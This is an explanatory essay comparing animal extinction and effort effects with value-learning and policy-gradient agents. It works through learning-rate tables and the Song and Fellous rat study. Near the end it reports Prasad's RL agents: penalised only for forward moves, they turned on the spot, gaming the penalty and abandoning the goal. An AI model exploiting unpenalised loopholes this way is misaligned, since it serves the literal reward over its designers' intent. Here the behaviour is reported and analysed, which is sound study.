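An animal's response usually lasts longer in extinction if it was rewarded only occasionally in training, but in a simple value learner it fades sooner. If a response is rewarded with probability q, the learner's estimate of its value settles around q, then falls to about q(1 − η)ⁿ after n unrewarded responses, where η is the learning rate. The estimate for a less frequently rewarded response starts lower, so it reaches any given threshold sooner.

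The table shows how many unrewarded responses it takes for the estimate to fall below 0.1. The second column uses a constant learning rate of 0.1, and the third multiplies that rate by the earlier chance of reward.

| Chance of reward in training | Constant learning rate | Rate multiplied by chance of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 22 |
| 50% | 16 | 32 |
| 25% | 9 | 37 |

The third column shows the usual animal result. It uses a simplified version of a fix that Song and Fellous (2014) proposed in *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards*. They suggest that the end of a reliable reward causes more arousal, which speeds up learning. In their full model, the arousal fades slowly during extinction.

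Song and Fellous also tested ten rats that took food pellets from tweezers. In the version with 20 training trials, the rats kept trying longest when the chance of food had been 50%, and gave up sooner when it had been 25% or 100%. A standard model predicted that persistence would always increase with the chance of reward. The model with an arousal term reproduced the peak at intermediate chances, and also the effect usually seen in animals after longer training. But the arousal term had to work differently during training and extinction, so the model fits the pattern but does less to explain it.

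A learner can also show the effect if it keeps track of recent rewards. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes an agent built by Redish and colleagues that used the time since its last reward to distinguish training from extinction. The effect isn't universal in animals either. *Affective–associative two-process theory* discusses experiments in which it reversed when the same subjects experienced both reward schedules.

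A simple policy gradient learner has no record of how often it was rewarded, apart from the strength of its habit. Suppose the probability of choosing a habit starts at 50%, the alternative earns nothing, and the policy follows the average update with a step size of 0.1. After 1,000 updates, that probability reaches 99% if the habit earns 1 point every time it is chosen, and 75% if it earns a point only 5% of those times. If the alternative then always earns 1 point and the habit earns nothing, the first policy needs another 1,000 updates to return to 50%, while the second needs only 50. If both had reached 99% before the change, both would need 1,000 updates.

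The animal effect is therefore no reason to expect that sparse reward will make a policy's habits especially durable. Rare penalties do remove habits slowly, but that is because they correct the policy less often.

A policy that remembers its earlier actions could behave more like an animal. Suppose a search agent succeeds during training only after many failed searches. It may learn to treat a run of failures as a reason to keep searching, much as Capaldi proposed for animals. It would then keep searching in a new task where no search can succeed, even if its parameters no longer change.

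### Effort

Animals may drop needless movements because they use energy or delay food. That explanation applies to a policy only when such movements lower its return.

Even then, the policy avoids only what the reward penalises. Prasad's agents could turn left, turn right or move forward, and only forward moves were penalised. The share of forward moves was 0.81 without a penalty and 0.73, 0.71, 0.00 and 0.00 at four increasing penalty levels. At the two highest levels, the agents must have spent their time turning on the spot, which was not penalised, whereas an animal trying to save energy would have kept still.

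Agents that had already been trained without the charge also stopped moving forward after Prasad introduced it, so failure to learn the task was not the only reason for the behaviour. It developed fully within 300,000 further steps, by which time the charge probably outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

Forward moves remained rare after the charge was removed, with an average share of 0.20. An agent that only turns never reaches the goal, so all its attempts earn the same reward and training has little basis for changing its behaviour. A hungry animal, by contrast, has a reason to start moving again even if it hasn't recently found food.
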